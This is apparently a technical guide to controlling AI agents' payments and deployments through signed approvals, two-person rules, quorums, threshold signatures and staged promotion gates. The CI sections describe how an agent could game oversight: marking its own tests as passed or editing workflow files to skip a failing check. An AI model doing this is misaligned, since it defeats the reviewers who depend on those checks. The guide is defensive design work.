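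Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is for agents that shop on a user's behalf. It is meant to let merchants check that the user authorized a particular purchase, and to establish who is accountable if something goes wrong. A "trusted surface", such as a screen on the user's phone, obtains the user's informed consent before it creates a signed mandate. In an earlier version, a user who was present signed a cart mandate listing the final products, amount, currency and destination. The merchant generated these details, so the agent couldn't misreport them to the user.

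Version 0.2 of the protocol classifies mandates as open or closed, according to FARIGATE, whose software verifies them. The user signs an open mandate, which sets limits and contains the agent's public key. According to Eco's guide to the protocol, when the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate with its own key without going back to the user. The merchant and the payment companies then check the closed mandate against every limit in the open one.

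An open mandate is therefore closer to a policy rule than to an approval of one action. It protects the user from an agent that exceeds the limits, but no person sees the final purchase before the agent makes it. That is reasonable for concert tickets that go on sale at midnight. For the supplier payment, an open mandate for "up to 50,000 euros" would let the agent choose the amount. A company that wanted a manager to approve the exact payment would need her signature on the final details.

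Schrock's protocol is the closest match to a signed approval of one exact payment, but it is the least established of the three. Schrock, whose company develops the protocol, published it as an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) without its endorsement. Software has checked mathematical models of the protocol for properties such as one-time use and the ban on approving one's own request. The main models leave out the WebAuthn challenge and the key directory, and Schrock warns against treating them as proof that a real deployment is safe. In August 2026, the step that verifies approvals before execution had only one implementation, which Schrock's project wrote and tested itself.

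| Protocol | What the person approves | Who signs what the receiving system checks | What an attacker would have to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests | the exact payment | the login server | the login server |
| AP2, cart mandate | the exact purchase | the user | the user's device or trusted surface |
| AP2, open mandate | limits for a later purchase | the user, then the agent | the agent, but only for purchases within the limits |
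| Schrock's draft | the exact action | the approver | the approver's device, the approval screen or the key directory |

CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests probably takes the least work for the 48,000-euro payment if the company already has a login server that supports both standards. A signature from the manager's own device requires a key directory, spare devices and a separate approval app. The extra work is worthwhile if the company wants protection from its own administrators, or may one day have to prove to a bank or court exactly what the manager approved.

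## Two-person approval

A manager's signature proves that she approved the supplier payment, but she may have made a mistake or may be working with the fraudster. Two-person approval requires a second person to approve the same payment before the executor makes it. One person's mistake or dishonesty is not enough to send the money, provided the second person decides independently.

### Launch keys, bank transfers and separation of duty

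The best-known example is the launch crew of a Minuteman nuclear missile. Each of the two officers has a key, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. The crew of another launch centre must turn its keys as well. US Air Force rules also require each person to be able to notice when the other does something incorrect or unauthorized. But the officers check only that the order is genuine, and the president can give it without anyone else's agreement. A two-person rule protects only the step it applies to, so two approvals of the 48,000-euro payment help little if one clerk can change the supplier's account number alone.

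In the version banks use, called maker-checker, one employee enters a transaction and another confirms it. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, described the general principle, separation of duty, which splits an operation into parts and gives them to different people. In their example, a company orders goods, records the delivery, records the invoice and authorizes the payment. An employee who could do all of this could order from an invented supplier and pay for goods that never arrived. Two employees could still conspire, so Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random, which makes it harder for conspirators to arrange to handle the same transaction.

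A small accounts department can't always give each employee a fixed role. With dynamic separation of duty, an employee may enter one payment and check another, but can't do both for the same payment. Nash and Poland described such a policy from commercial practice and showed that the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's security criteria of the time couldn't enforce it on their own. An approval queue can enforce it because it records who did what to each proposal.

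### The rules that code has to enforce

For the payment, the executor's check could look like this:

```
people = the people behind all valid approvals of digest(intent)

require count(people) >= 2
require every person in people is on the approver list
require requester(intent) is not in people
require on_behalf_of(intent) is not in people
```

The check counts people rather than accounts, because a manager with both an ordinary and an administrator account could otherwise approve twice. The company also has to prevent anyone from signing in as somebody else. To block one way of doing this, AWS began in February to require a six-digit code for each vote, sent to the approver's registered email address (AWS, 2026). Without the code, an administrator of the sign-in service could reset an approver's credentials and vote in their place. The code gives less protection if the same administrator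 also controls the company's mailboxes.

Both approvals must contain the same digest of the payment, so if somebody corrects the amount after the first manager approves, both managers must approve the new payment.

Products differ on whether requesters may approve their own requests. Oracle's software for managing employees' access doesn't allow this, even when the request is for someone else, according to Oracle's *Advanced Access Requests Can't Be Approved by the Requester*. Snowflake, a cloud database company, made its two-person check generally available in August 2026. According to Snowflake's *CREATE MULTI PARTY APPROVAL POLICY*, a protected operation needs two approvals by default, but one may come from the requester. This still involves two people, as maker-checker does. But if an administrator lowers the required number of approvals to one and leaves self-approval on, a requester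 who is also an approver may be able to act alone.

A ban on self-approval can fail when an agent submits the request. Suppose a clerk tells the accounts agent to pay an invoice and the agent submits the proposal under its own account. The software records the agent as the requester, so the clerk can approve a payment she asked for. The executor therefore needs a separate `on_behalf_of` field, filled in from the clerk's authenticated session and not from anything the agent writes. If the agent runs on a schedule, the field should name whoever controls its instructions.

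Nobody should be able to change the approver list alone. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, an administrator can change an active approval team's members or threshold only with the team's approval. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* describes broader protection, in which every policy must include a rule requiring approval for changes to the policy itself and to some single sign-on settings, because someone who controls those settings can decide who signs in as an approver. Resetting an approver's password also requires approval.

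Google's version for Workspace, its office software, seems weaker in this respect. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* explains how a super administrator can turn the feature off, and the instructions don't include a second approval for that step. If none is required, an attacker with one super administrator's account could turn off the check and then change the setting it protected.

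### Whether an agent can be one of the two

An agent can be the maker, meaning it prepares a payment and someone else confirms it. Whether the agent and the confirmer count as two parties depends on what the company wants protection from.

Maker-checker deters fraud partly because a dishonest checker has to persuade a colleague to take part, and the colleague may refuse or report her. The accounts agent offers no such protection if the manager can tell it what to propose. She could have it prepare a payment to her own account and then approve the payment herself, which would leave one person in control of both steps.

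The separation is stronger if the manager can't influence the agent. Suppose the agent takes invoices only from the suppliers' portal, and nobody in the finance department can change its instructions. The manager then can't start a payment alone, much as she couldn't with an ordinary program that pays recurring bills. But an outsider who plants a false invoice still has to fool only the manager, because the agent may pass the invoice on. For payments that need protection from both the manager and outsiders, the company should require two people in addition to the agent.

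The same applies to a second agent that reviews the first. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes having several evaluators examine the same structured record before an agent's action can run. It recommends different kinds of evaluator, such as a rule checker, a check of the system's current state, a simulation and, for exceptional cases, a person, because each kind misses different things. A rule checker might apply a rule correctly to outdated information, while a person might understand the purpose of a change but overlook a malformed field.

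This is a good reason to let automated reviewers block an action, but not to count them as human approvers, because two copies of one model are likely to make similar mistakes and the person who administers both can change both. Snowflake excludes service users, the accounts that programs use, from its approver lists.

### Quorums in cloud services

If a rule names two approvers and requires both, nothing can be approved while one of them is ill. A k-of-n rule instead lists n people and requires approval from any k of them, called a quorum. In an example from AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, a team has five approvers and a threshold of three, and AWS carries out the operation as soon as the third person approves.

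Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a stricter arrangement for hardware that stores encryption keys. Each administrator approves an operation by signing a challenge with a private key that Google never receives. Proposing, approving and executing an operation require separate permissions, and Google Cloud advises customers not to give one person all of them.

| Service | Approvals needed | When a request fails | Who carries out an approved request |
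|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Multi-party approval | at least 2, from a team of at least 3 | too few approvals within 24 hours | AWS, automatically |
| Snowflake | 2 by default | one rejection, or too few approvals within 3 days by default | the requester, by repeating the exact statement within 3 days |
| Google Workspace | 1, from a second administrator | a denial, or no answer within 3 days | Google, automatically |
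| Google Cloud HSM | set by the customer, for example 3 of 5 | too few signatures within 24 hours | an administrator, before the proposal expires |

All four services treat no response as a refusal. AWS carries out the operation with the requester's own permissions and checks them again at the end, so the approvers can't give the requester new permissions. Snowflake requires the requester to repeat the same statement, which ties the approval to the text of the command. But the same text can have a different effect three days later, so a migration would still need a check of the data just before it runs.

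None of these services could approve the supplier payment. According to *What is Multi-party approval?*, AWS's service covers only a few operations, mainly access to isolated backups and the import of root certificates for payment keys. Snowflake's covers security settings and how long the service keeps old data, but not deleting a column. The company could use such services to protect the backups it would need after a failed migration, but it must build the two-person check for the payment and the migration into its own executor.

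A larger team makes it easier to find approvers, but can also let through more bad requests. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of bad requests, independently of the others, and has a 90 percent chance of being available in time. The two columns on bad requests assume that everyone on the team answers if needed.

| Rule | Bad requests approved if rejections don't end the vote | Bad requests approved if one rejection ends it | Chance that enough people are available |
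|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 4% | 4% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 4% | 97.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 26.3% | 4% | over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.8% | 99.1% |

Under a 2-of-5 rule with no veto, a bad request can pass if only two of the five reviewers are careless, so it is more likely to pass than with a single reviewer. Snowflake avoids this by letting one rejection end a request, which means the first two people to answer must both approve. But this works only if a reviewer who notices a problem clicks "reject" instead of leaving the request for somebody else.

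Teams also shrink as people change jobs. AWS's *Create an approval team* recommends requiring fewer approvals than the team has members. For its key-storage hardware, AWS advises having at least two more officers than the quorum requires. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to send a team a test request to see who still responds, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026).

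### Threshold signatures

In the Google Cloud arrangement, each approver produces a separate signature. With a threshold signature, k of n people produce one signature together, and the receiving system checks it against one public key. This suits a system that can store only one key for the company. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes threshold signing as a way to reduce the risk that one stolen key gives away control of an account.

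For a 2-of-3 rule, a trusted program picks a random number a and defines the line f(x) = s + ax, where s is the private key. All calculations use remainders after division by a large prime number. The program gives the three managers f(1), f(2) and f(3), one value each. Any two managers can combine their values to calculate s, for example as 2f(1) − f(2), but a single manager can't learn anything about s from one value.

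The managers can sign without reconstructing s. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer computes z = r + cs, where r is a secret one-time number and c is a digest that depends on the payment. The first two managers choose their own one-time numbers, r₁ and r₂, and each computes one part:

```
manager 1:   z1 = r1 + 2c·f(1)
manager 2:   z2 = r2 − c·f(2)

z1 + z2 = (r1 + r2) + c·(2f(1) − f(2)) = r + cs
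```

The signers' partial signatures add up to an ordinary signature, and no computer holds the private key s during signing. FROST, a protocol published as RFC 9591 in 2024, works this way and also protects against attackers who start several signing sessions at once. If a single program created the key shares, it held s at that time and has to delete it.

A threshold signature proves that two key shares were used, but not whose they were. The executor therefore can't use it to check that the requester wasn't one of the signers, so the company needs individual approvals as well. The managers must also view the payment on a trustworthy screen, because a misleading one can fool several signers at once, as happened at Bybit.

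### The arithmetic of independence

If each reviewer misses 20 percent of bad requests, two independent reviewers will both miss 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), and three will all miss 0.8 percent. "Independent" means that the second reviewer is no more likely to miss a request when the first has missed it.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause. In 10 percent of bad requests, the screen misleads everyone. Each reviewer still misses 20 percent overall, so in the other 90 percent of cases the individual miss rate x has to satisfy 0.1 + 0.9x = 0.2, which gives x = 0.111. The share that both miss is then:

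0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111² ≈ 0.111

Two reviewers therefore miss about 11 percent instead of 4. A third reduces this only to 10.1 percent, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 10. If the company instead corrected half of the misleading screens, two reviewers would miss about 6 percent.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands provides a small test of whether people and a model make mistakes independently. If they did, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the model missed. They caught only six, so people and the model tended to miss the same commands.

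Adding a second reviewer can also make both less careful, since each may rely on the other. If each reviewer's miss rate rises from 20 to 45 percent, both will miss about 20 percent of bad requests (0.45 × 0.45), roughly the same share that one reviewer missed working alone.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank handled the payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. In August 2020 it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent them almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. Three people had approved the payment. Judge Jesse Furman described how this happened in his February 2021 decision, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

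To process the interest, employees had to enter it in the bank's software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To keep the principal from leaving the bank, they had to direct it to an internal account by filling in three fields. The maker, a contractor in India, filled in only the one labelled "principal". A second contractor checked the entry, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed, contrary to the bank's manual, that the one field was enough. The software then warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave and the message didn't include the amount.

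One case can't show how often three approvers fail, since nobody reports the mistakes that the same procedure catches. But this case closely matches the shared-cause calculation. The approvers checked the same fields and had the same wrong idea of what those fields did, so a fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. Any of them would have had a good chance of stopping it if the screen had shown the total about to leave the bank.

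Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court reversed his decision in September 2022.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass and colleagues, 2018) tested this practice by planting two errors in a simulated treatment. Of the nurses assigned to a single check, 9 percent noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and 54 percent noticed a wrong vial. With a double check, the figures were 33 and 100 percent.

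Independent checks would have raised the first figure from 9 to 17 percent and the second from 54 to 79 percent. The pairs did better, perhaps because they talked to each other. But only 43 pairs took part, and the wrong-dose result was uncertain enough to be consistent with no benefit.

In practice, double checks may not be independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, nurses independently checked only 36, or 1 percent. For 92.5 percent, they made a "primed" check, in which one nurse gives the other information that may influence the second nurse's answer, such as the dose the first nurse has just calculated.

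For these 3,563 doses, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. When the check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds were 29 percent lower, a statistically significant difference. Nurses may check more carefully when they have decided that a dose needs it, but careful nurses may also choose to check more often. Koyama and colleagues (2020) systematically reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking.

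These studies show that a rule requiring two checks can produce thousands of second checks that add little. They don't show that independent checks fail, since the nurses in the largest study hardly ever made any. Software can help by keeping the reviewers apart. For the payment, the approval page should hide the first manager's decision and comments until the second has answered. One manager could compare the account number with the signed contract while the other confirms the delivery with the warehouse, although each detail then gets only one check. For the migration, one engineer could read the script while another examines the results of a trial run on a copy of the production data.

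### Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera to a database. Whoever uses the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act's introductory text also says that one of the two people may be the system's operator and that automatically logging the separate verifications can be enough. Such a log doesn't show whether the second person looked at the faces before agreeing with the first.

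The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for this category of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Emergency access and later review

When a second approver can't be found in time, emergency access, also known as break-glass access, lets one named person act alone. The company can keep a separate credential that expires after a set time, such as an hour, and triggers an alert to the usual approvers as soon as someone uses it. The user has to record a reason, and a colleague reviews every use by the next working day. The agent must not be able to access this credential or declare an emergency.

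Reviewing an action afterwards can reveal misuse but can't bring back the money, so it suits actions that limit damage, such as stopping a migration that has started to delete addresses. For the payment, the company could let one manager cancel a transfer alone but require a second person to approve sending one, since a late fee costs far less than 48,000 euros paid to a fraudster.

Cloud providers differ in whether they can help when a customer can't get the required approvals. Snowflake's support staff can intervene after a formal request, for instance if all the approvers are unavailable. This makes the support desk part of the approval boundary, because an attacker who deceived it could bypass every approver. Google Cloud can't restore access if a customer loses too many keys to form a quorum. The customer must also renew the hardware instance by quorum approval at least every 730 days,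 so without a quorum the instance eventually stops working.

Emergency access can also become routine. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital system that let staff open patient records outside their normal permissions. Staff used this access so often that the researchers no longer considered it an exception. A company should therefore track how often emergency access is used, as well as review each use.

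## Staged promotion gates for code, data and configuration

The team can find out how many addresses the migration script will lose by first running it where a failure does little harm. Even two independent reviewers can't tell this from the script alone. With staged promotion, a change moves through a series of environments, such as a development database, a test copy and the live database, and must pass a promotion gate before each move. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes these gates as a ladder on which independent evidence about a change accumulates before it reaches production. The ladder is the paper's own synthesis, not an industry standard, and companies arrange their gates differently.

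### Separate credentials and one unchanged artifact

The agent can change only the first environment. Each later environment has its own credential, which belongs to the pipeline, the software that builds, tests and deploys changes. The pipeline is therefore the executor for deployments, and the agent can't skip a gate by connecting to the next database itself. The test job must not have the production credential, because a faulty script could then delete the live addresses during its own test.

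For the migration, the stages could look like this:

| Environment | Customers in it | Who can change it | Gate before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | a few hundred made-up ones | the agent | automated tests and a review of the code |
| Test | a recent copy of all real ones | the pipeline, with the test credential | a count of every address, then approval of the plan |
| Production, first exposure | 1 percent of real ones | the pipeline, with the production credential | a week without mismatches |
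| Production | all real ones | the pipeline, with the production credential | a separate approval to delete the old column |

The pipeline builds the change once into an artifact, a fixed package of files, and records its digest. Every later environment receives the artifact with that digest. If the pipeline built it again for production, it might pick up a newer library version, and the tests would have covered different software. A few settings, such as the database address, have to differ between environments. These stay outside the artifact, so they need their own review.

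### From the agent's branch to the main branch

On GitHub, where many companies keep their code, the agent's first environment includes a branch, a separate line of versions where changes don't affect the main branch. The agent saves its changes there as commits, which are snapshots of the files, and opens a pull request to have them merged into the main branch.

GitHub says its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request. The person who asked for the work can't approve it either, which prevents someone from using the agent to get around a two-person rule. If the agent runs on a schedule, GitHub attributes its work to whoever created the schedule.

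By default, the pipeline doesn't test the agent's code until someone with write access has looked at it and clicked a button, because running a test executes whatever the agent has written, with the same access as the test job. An administrator can turn this requirement off, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its stored secrets.

The main branch needs its own protection. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists rules a company can turn on, such as requiring a minimum number of approving reviews, successful automated checks and a successful deployment to a test environment before a merge. Another optional setting dismisses an approval when the proposed change differs from the one the reviewer saw, much like an approval bound to a digest.

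Some of the details are weaker than they sound:

- Administrators are exempt from the rules unless the company removes the exemption.
- A required check counts as passed if the pipeline skipped it.
- Anyone with write access, including a program, can report a check as successful. To prevent this, the company has to name the one application whose report counts.

An agent with a general write token could therefore mark its own tests as passed.

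The reviewer also no longer has to be a person. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub's reviewing model submit approvals that count towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, and a company can restrict it to certain file paths. Allowing it for documentation seems reasonable, but a company that requires one approval and turns the feature on for the whole repository no longer guarantees that a person reviews the migration before it is merged.

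### Testing on a copy and reviewing the plan

After the merge, the pipeline restores last night's backup into the test environment and runs the script there. This also tests the backup, which many teams don't do until they need it. The pipeline then compares the new table with the old column. In the example, the old column has 212,000 addresses and the new table has 210,100, so the gate rejects the change and returns the difference of 1,900 to the agent.

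The copy contains real customers' addresses, so the agent shouldn't be able to read it. The pipeline can instead return counts and the pattern of each address it couldn't convert, with letters and digits replaced by placeholders. Replacing the real addresses with invented ones before the test would be safer for the customers, but it might remove the unusual formats that cause the failure.

Once a corrected script accounts for every address, the team writes a plan for the reviewer. It includes the artifact's digest, the results on the copy, the conditions that should stop the rollout, and instructions for undoing each step. The reviewer can read what the script did to 212,000 real addresses the night before, so she no longer has to predict its effect from its code. Customers may have entered new formats since the backup, so the pipeline repeats the count in production.

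### Approval for production

On GitHub, a company can require this approval at a stage called a deployment environment. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that an environment can hold its own secrets, which a job can't read until a required reviewer approves the job. The migration job therefore has no production password before it is approved.

A GitHub environment can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, but one approval is enough, so an environment rule alone can't require two independent reviews. A separate setting stops people from approving deployments they started. By default, administrators can bypass the rules. The "protected branches only" option lets every branch deploy if the repository has no protected branches. On GitHub's cheaper plans, required reviewers work only for public repositories, so a small company's private code may have no such gate.

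Secrets also need care if the company runs jobs on its own machines, because GitHub doesn't isolate those jobs in a container. An unapproved job could leave behind a program that reads the secrets when an approved job later runs on the same machine. Running production deployments on a separate machine avoids this.

### Build provenance and checks at deployment

An approval for the environment doesn't prove that the artifact came from the reviewed code. Someone could have built it on a laptop and uploaded it under the right name. Build provenance is a record of where and how an artifact was built, and an attestation is a signed statement containing this record. GitHub's *Artifact Attestations is generally available* (2024) describes attestations that link an artifact to the build process that produced it. Because the signature covers the artifact's digest, nobody can attach the statement to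 a different file.

The receiving system has to check the attestation, just as an executor has to check a manager's signature. Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, which starts programs from packages called container images. An admission controller examines each image before Kubernetes accepts it. GitHub supplies a policy that makes the controller reject images from outside the company's own GitHub organization. Once installed, the policy has no effect until an administrator labels each part of the cluster where it should apply.

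This default policy blocks images from outside the organization, but probably not one that the company's pipeline built from an agent's unreviewed branch. The company needs a stricter condition, for example that the build used the main branch. GitHub's *Enforce admission policies with artifact attestations in Kubernetes using OPA Gatekeeper* (2025) describes a similar controller that can also require custom attestations. The test job could sign an attestation that the artifact passed the test on the copy, provided the agent can't use the signing key. A database has no admission controller, so the pipeline's production job has to verify these attestations before it runs the migration script.

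Provenance is silent about quality. A script that deletes 1,900 addresses can have a perfectly valid attestation.

### Staged publishing of packages

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, distributes code that other people's programs may install automatically within minutes, so a bad release is hard to take back. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced an approval gate for these releases in May. The pipeline uploads the finished package to a queue, where nobody else can install it. A maintainer can download and inspect it, then approve it with a second factor, such as a security key.

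The pipeline's identity can be limited to staging packages, so the registry rejects any attempt to publish directly. According to npm, the short-lived tokens the pipeline receives also can't approve a staged package. An agent that takes over the pipeline could then add packages to the queue but not release any from it.

This protection depends on maintainers disabling ordinary publishing, which otherwise continues to work alongside the queue. npm warns in its documentation that adding staged publishing doesn't by itself make an account more secure. The main danger is older tokens that skip the second factor, and npm advises maintainers to delete them. npm is also introducing batch approval, which lets maintainers approve up to 100 packages with one confirmation. This saves time for projects that release many packages together, but it encourages the same careless approvals that long queues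 produce.

### Files that control the gates

The pipeline's instructions, like approval rules, are often in the repository that the agent edits. An agent whose migration fails the address count could change the test, or edit the workflow file so that the pipeline skips it. A coding agent may well do this without malice, simply because it has to make a failing build succeed.

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied 26,999 pull requests that developers and agents opened in popular public projects in June and July 2025. About 4.5 percent of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and deployment files, such as workflows. Of these, 43.1 percent in one dataset and 56.2 percent in the other merged without outside review, with a median merge time of under 31 minutes. Among contributors without write access, the odds of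 a human review were 63.7 percent lower for agents than for people.

These figures cover only merged pull requests, so they leave out bad changes that reviewers rejected. The developer who started the agent may also have read the change before merging it. One dataset lacked the file lists for 94.5 percent of Claude Code's pull requests, so the results provide little evidence about that agent. Even so, a large share of the changes that could alter a project's checks had no recorded review.

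Careful review is slow, which may explain why people skip it. In the larger dataset, changing deployment files as well as code added a median of 13 hours to reviewed pull requests. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend strict access rules based on file paths. On GitHub, a company can name code owners for the workflow files, the deployment rules and the migration tests, and require their approval for any change to those files. The list of code owners must be protected too, or the agent could propose a new owner in an ordinary pull request.

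Old copies of these files can be dangerous too. Some GitHub workflows run with access to secrets when someone opens a pull request. Until December 2025, GitHub could take the workflow from the branch the pull request targeted, and an old branch might still contain a vulnerable version that the team had already fixed elsewhere. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that GitHub now always uses the version on the default branch.

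### When the approved file is unchanged

Protecting the workflow file isn't enough if the workflow reads other files. Suppose the reviewer approves `deploy.yml`, which runs the migration script that reads its list of address formats from `formats.yml`. If someone removes a format from that list after the approval, the digest of `deploy.yml` stays the same, but the run loses addresses.

Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, defines a run's authority set, A(R, t), as the files that the run is configured to read for a task t in a repository R. An approval that covers a set of files S is *sound* if S contains every file in A(R, t), and *exact* if S equals A(R, t). A sound approval ends whenever a file in the authority set changes. An exact one also survives changes to any other file, so reviewers don't have to re-approve needlessly.

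To measure how often the problem arises, Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed a file in the authority set, and 296 of those (54.6 percent) left the approved file itself untouched. All the commits were ordinary development, with no attacker involved.

The share is uncertain because one repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits, and excluding it lowers the share to 43.6 percent. Hossen also chose repositories in which the approved file refers to others, so the result doesn't apply to software in general. But deployment files commonly refer to other files, and even at the lower figure, a check on one file would miss a large share of the relevant changes.

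The proposed check computes one digest over the whole set. In simplified form:

```
records = []
for path in sorted(authority_set):
    records.append(path + digest(contents of path))
approved_digest = digest(records)
```

Before the run, the gate recomputes the digest from the current files and blocks the run if the digest has changed. If a tool loads every file in a directory, the set must also include the directory's file list, so that adding a file changes the digest.

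Hossen tried the check on local copies of two public projects. In one, an added block of text let a deployed program write to a storage area that it could previously only read. In the other, a one-line edit lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. Both edits passed a check against a digest of the approved file but failed one against a digest of the authority set. With the authority-set digest, a standing approval would need renewal on about one commit in ten, roughly twice as often as with the single-file digest.

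Listing the files is the harder problem. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, to produce the digest for four tasks. They computed it correctly in 61 of 62 runs, and the set contained all the necessary files in 59. For one deployment with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files, 16 runs produced five different sets. Two of those runs omitted all 42 Terraform files, and neither record showed that they were missing. People also found the task difficult. Of the 30 sets that Hossen audited by hand, only eight needed no correction.

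The gate therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's list. It can use a list that the team maintains and reviews, or include whole directories and accept some unnecessary renewals. Terraform can also save a plan that contains the configuration it came from, and applying that plan carries out the planned operations.

For a single deployment like the migration, approving one commit and running exactly that commit is simpler and covers every file in the repository. Hossen recommends this wherever possible. The authority set is for approvals that must last while the repository changes, such as a rule that lets an agent run a deployment command for several weeks. Neither method covers what the run reads from outside the repository, such as external packages or the current state of the cloud account.

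### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

All the gates described so far can pass a change that fails on real machines. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a configuration update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks, and Windows computers that received it crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update went out at 04:09 UTC, and the company withdrew it 78 minutes later.

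CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition file, which listed 21 input values for one kind of detection rule, and the program on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. The company's tests and earlier rules accepted anything in position 21, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules on 19 July required a specific value there. When the program tried to read it, it went past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

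The automatic validator had passed the new rule because it also assumed 21 values. CrowdStrike says it went ahead because of that result, a successful stress test from March and four earlier releases that had worked. A reviewer would have seen the same misleading evidence, and so would a second or third. Releasing the rule to a small group of computers first would have provided different evidence, because the crash came as soon as Windows next sent the program a certain kind of internal message.

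CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules skipped these stages because the company classed them as configuration rather than code, and because they had to reach customers quickly to be useful against new attacks. But a configuration file that can crash a computer needs the same caution as code. This fault appeared almost at once, so a short first stage would have been enough to reveal it and would have delayed protection only slightly.

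After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing updates to a trial group first and then to successively larger groups, pausing after each step to collect measurements. It also let customers choose when and where to receive updates. Withdrawing the file had protected computers that came online later but hadn't repaired those that had already crashed. On 29 July, ten days after the outage, the company reported that the number of its Windows installations online was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update.

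### Exposing the migration gradually

The migration script can't follow CrowdStrike's new procedure as it stands, because deleting a column affects every customer at once. The team has to split it into steps that it can reverse:

1. The pipeline creates the new table and copies the addresses. The application still reads the old column but writes every change to both places.
2. For 1 percent of customers, chosen at random, the application reads from the new table and compares the result with the old column.
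3. The pipeline raises the share to 10, 50 and then 100 percent, with a pause after each increase.
4. A month later, after a separate approval, the pipeline renames the old column. Any forgotten program that still uses it fails visibly, and the team can restore the name in seconds.
5. If nothing fails for a week, the pipeline deletes the column.

A monitoring program that the agent can't change should stop the rollout automatically if it finds a mismatch, if errors rise above a limit set in the plan, or if measurements stop arriving. Resuming the rollout should require approval, but stopping it should not. Until the fourth step, the team can undo the change by switching the application back to the old column, which is still complete because the application has kept writing to it. After the deletion, the team would have to restore a backup into a separate database and copy over only the missing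 addresses.

A small first group reveals common faults but can miss rare ones. If a fault affects a share p of customers, the chance that a random group of n includes at least one affected customer is about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,900 bad addresses among 212,000, a group of 2,120 customers would contain about 19, so the monitor would almost certainly find one. If only 20 addresses were bad, the group would have an 82 percent chance of containing none. The team can avoid this problem for the copied data by comparing all 212,000 addresses, but it has to rely on the later, larger groups to find faults in the application's behaviour. Some faults also take time to appear, such as an error in the program that prints month-end invoices.

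Deployments suit this approach partly because much of the tooling for undoing them already exists. For this reason, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls software engineering the field in which reversing an agent's action is most practical. It still treats starting a deployment as a high-consequence action that the agent has to escalate, and under its rules a helper agent that only writes tests has no authority to start one.

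### Effects that can't be rehearsed

The 48,000-euro payment can't usefully be staged. The company could send the supplier 1 percent, or 480 euros, and wait, but a fraudster who controlled the account would accept the small payment and then the large one. A bank's test system can show that the executor formats the payment correctly, but not whether the company owes the money or whether the account is the right one. Those facts are specific to this payment, so they need the binding, signatures and independent checks that apply to a single action.

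Emails are a partial exception. An agent that has to email 50,000 customers can send the first 500 messages, then wait for a person to read the replies before sending the rest. This limits the damage from a wrong price or a broken link, but nobody can recall the first 500, and staging doesn't work for a single email, such as one to a regulator.

Gates are still useful for the software that makes the payments. Suppose the company wants to raise the limit for payments without approval from 2,000 to 5,000 euros. Before the new rule takes effect, the pipeline can run last month's proposals through both versions of the policy, without paying anyone, and list every payment that would no longer need a manager's approval. The finance department can then check whether managers had rejected any of those payments.

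## The mechanisms compared on the same two actions

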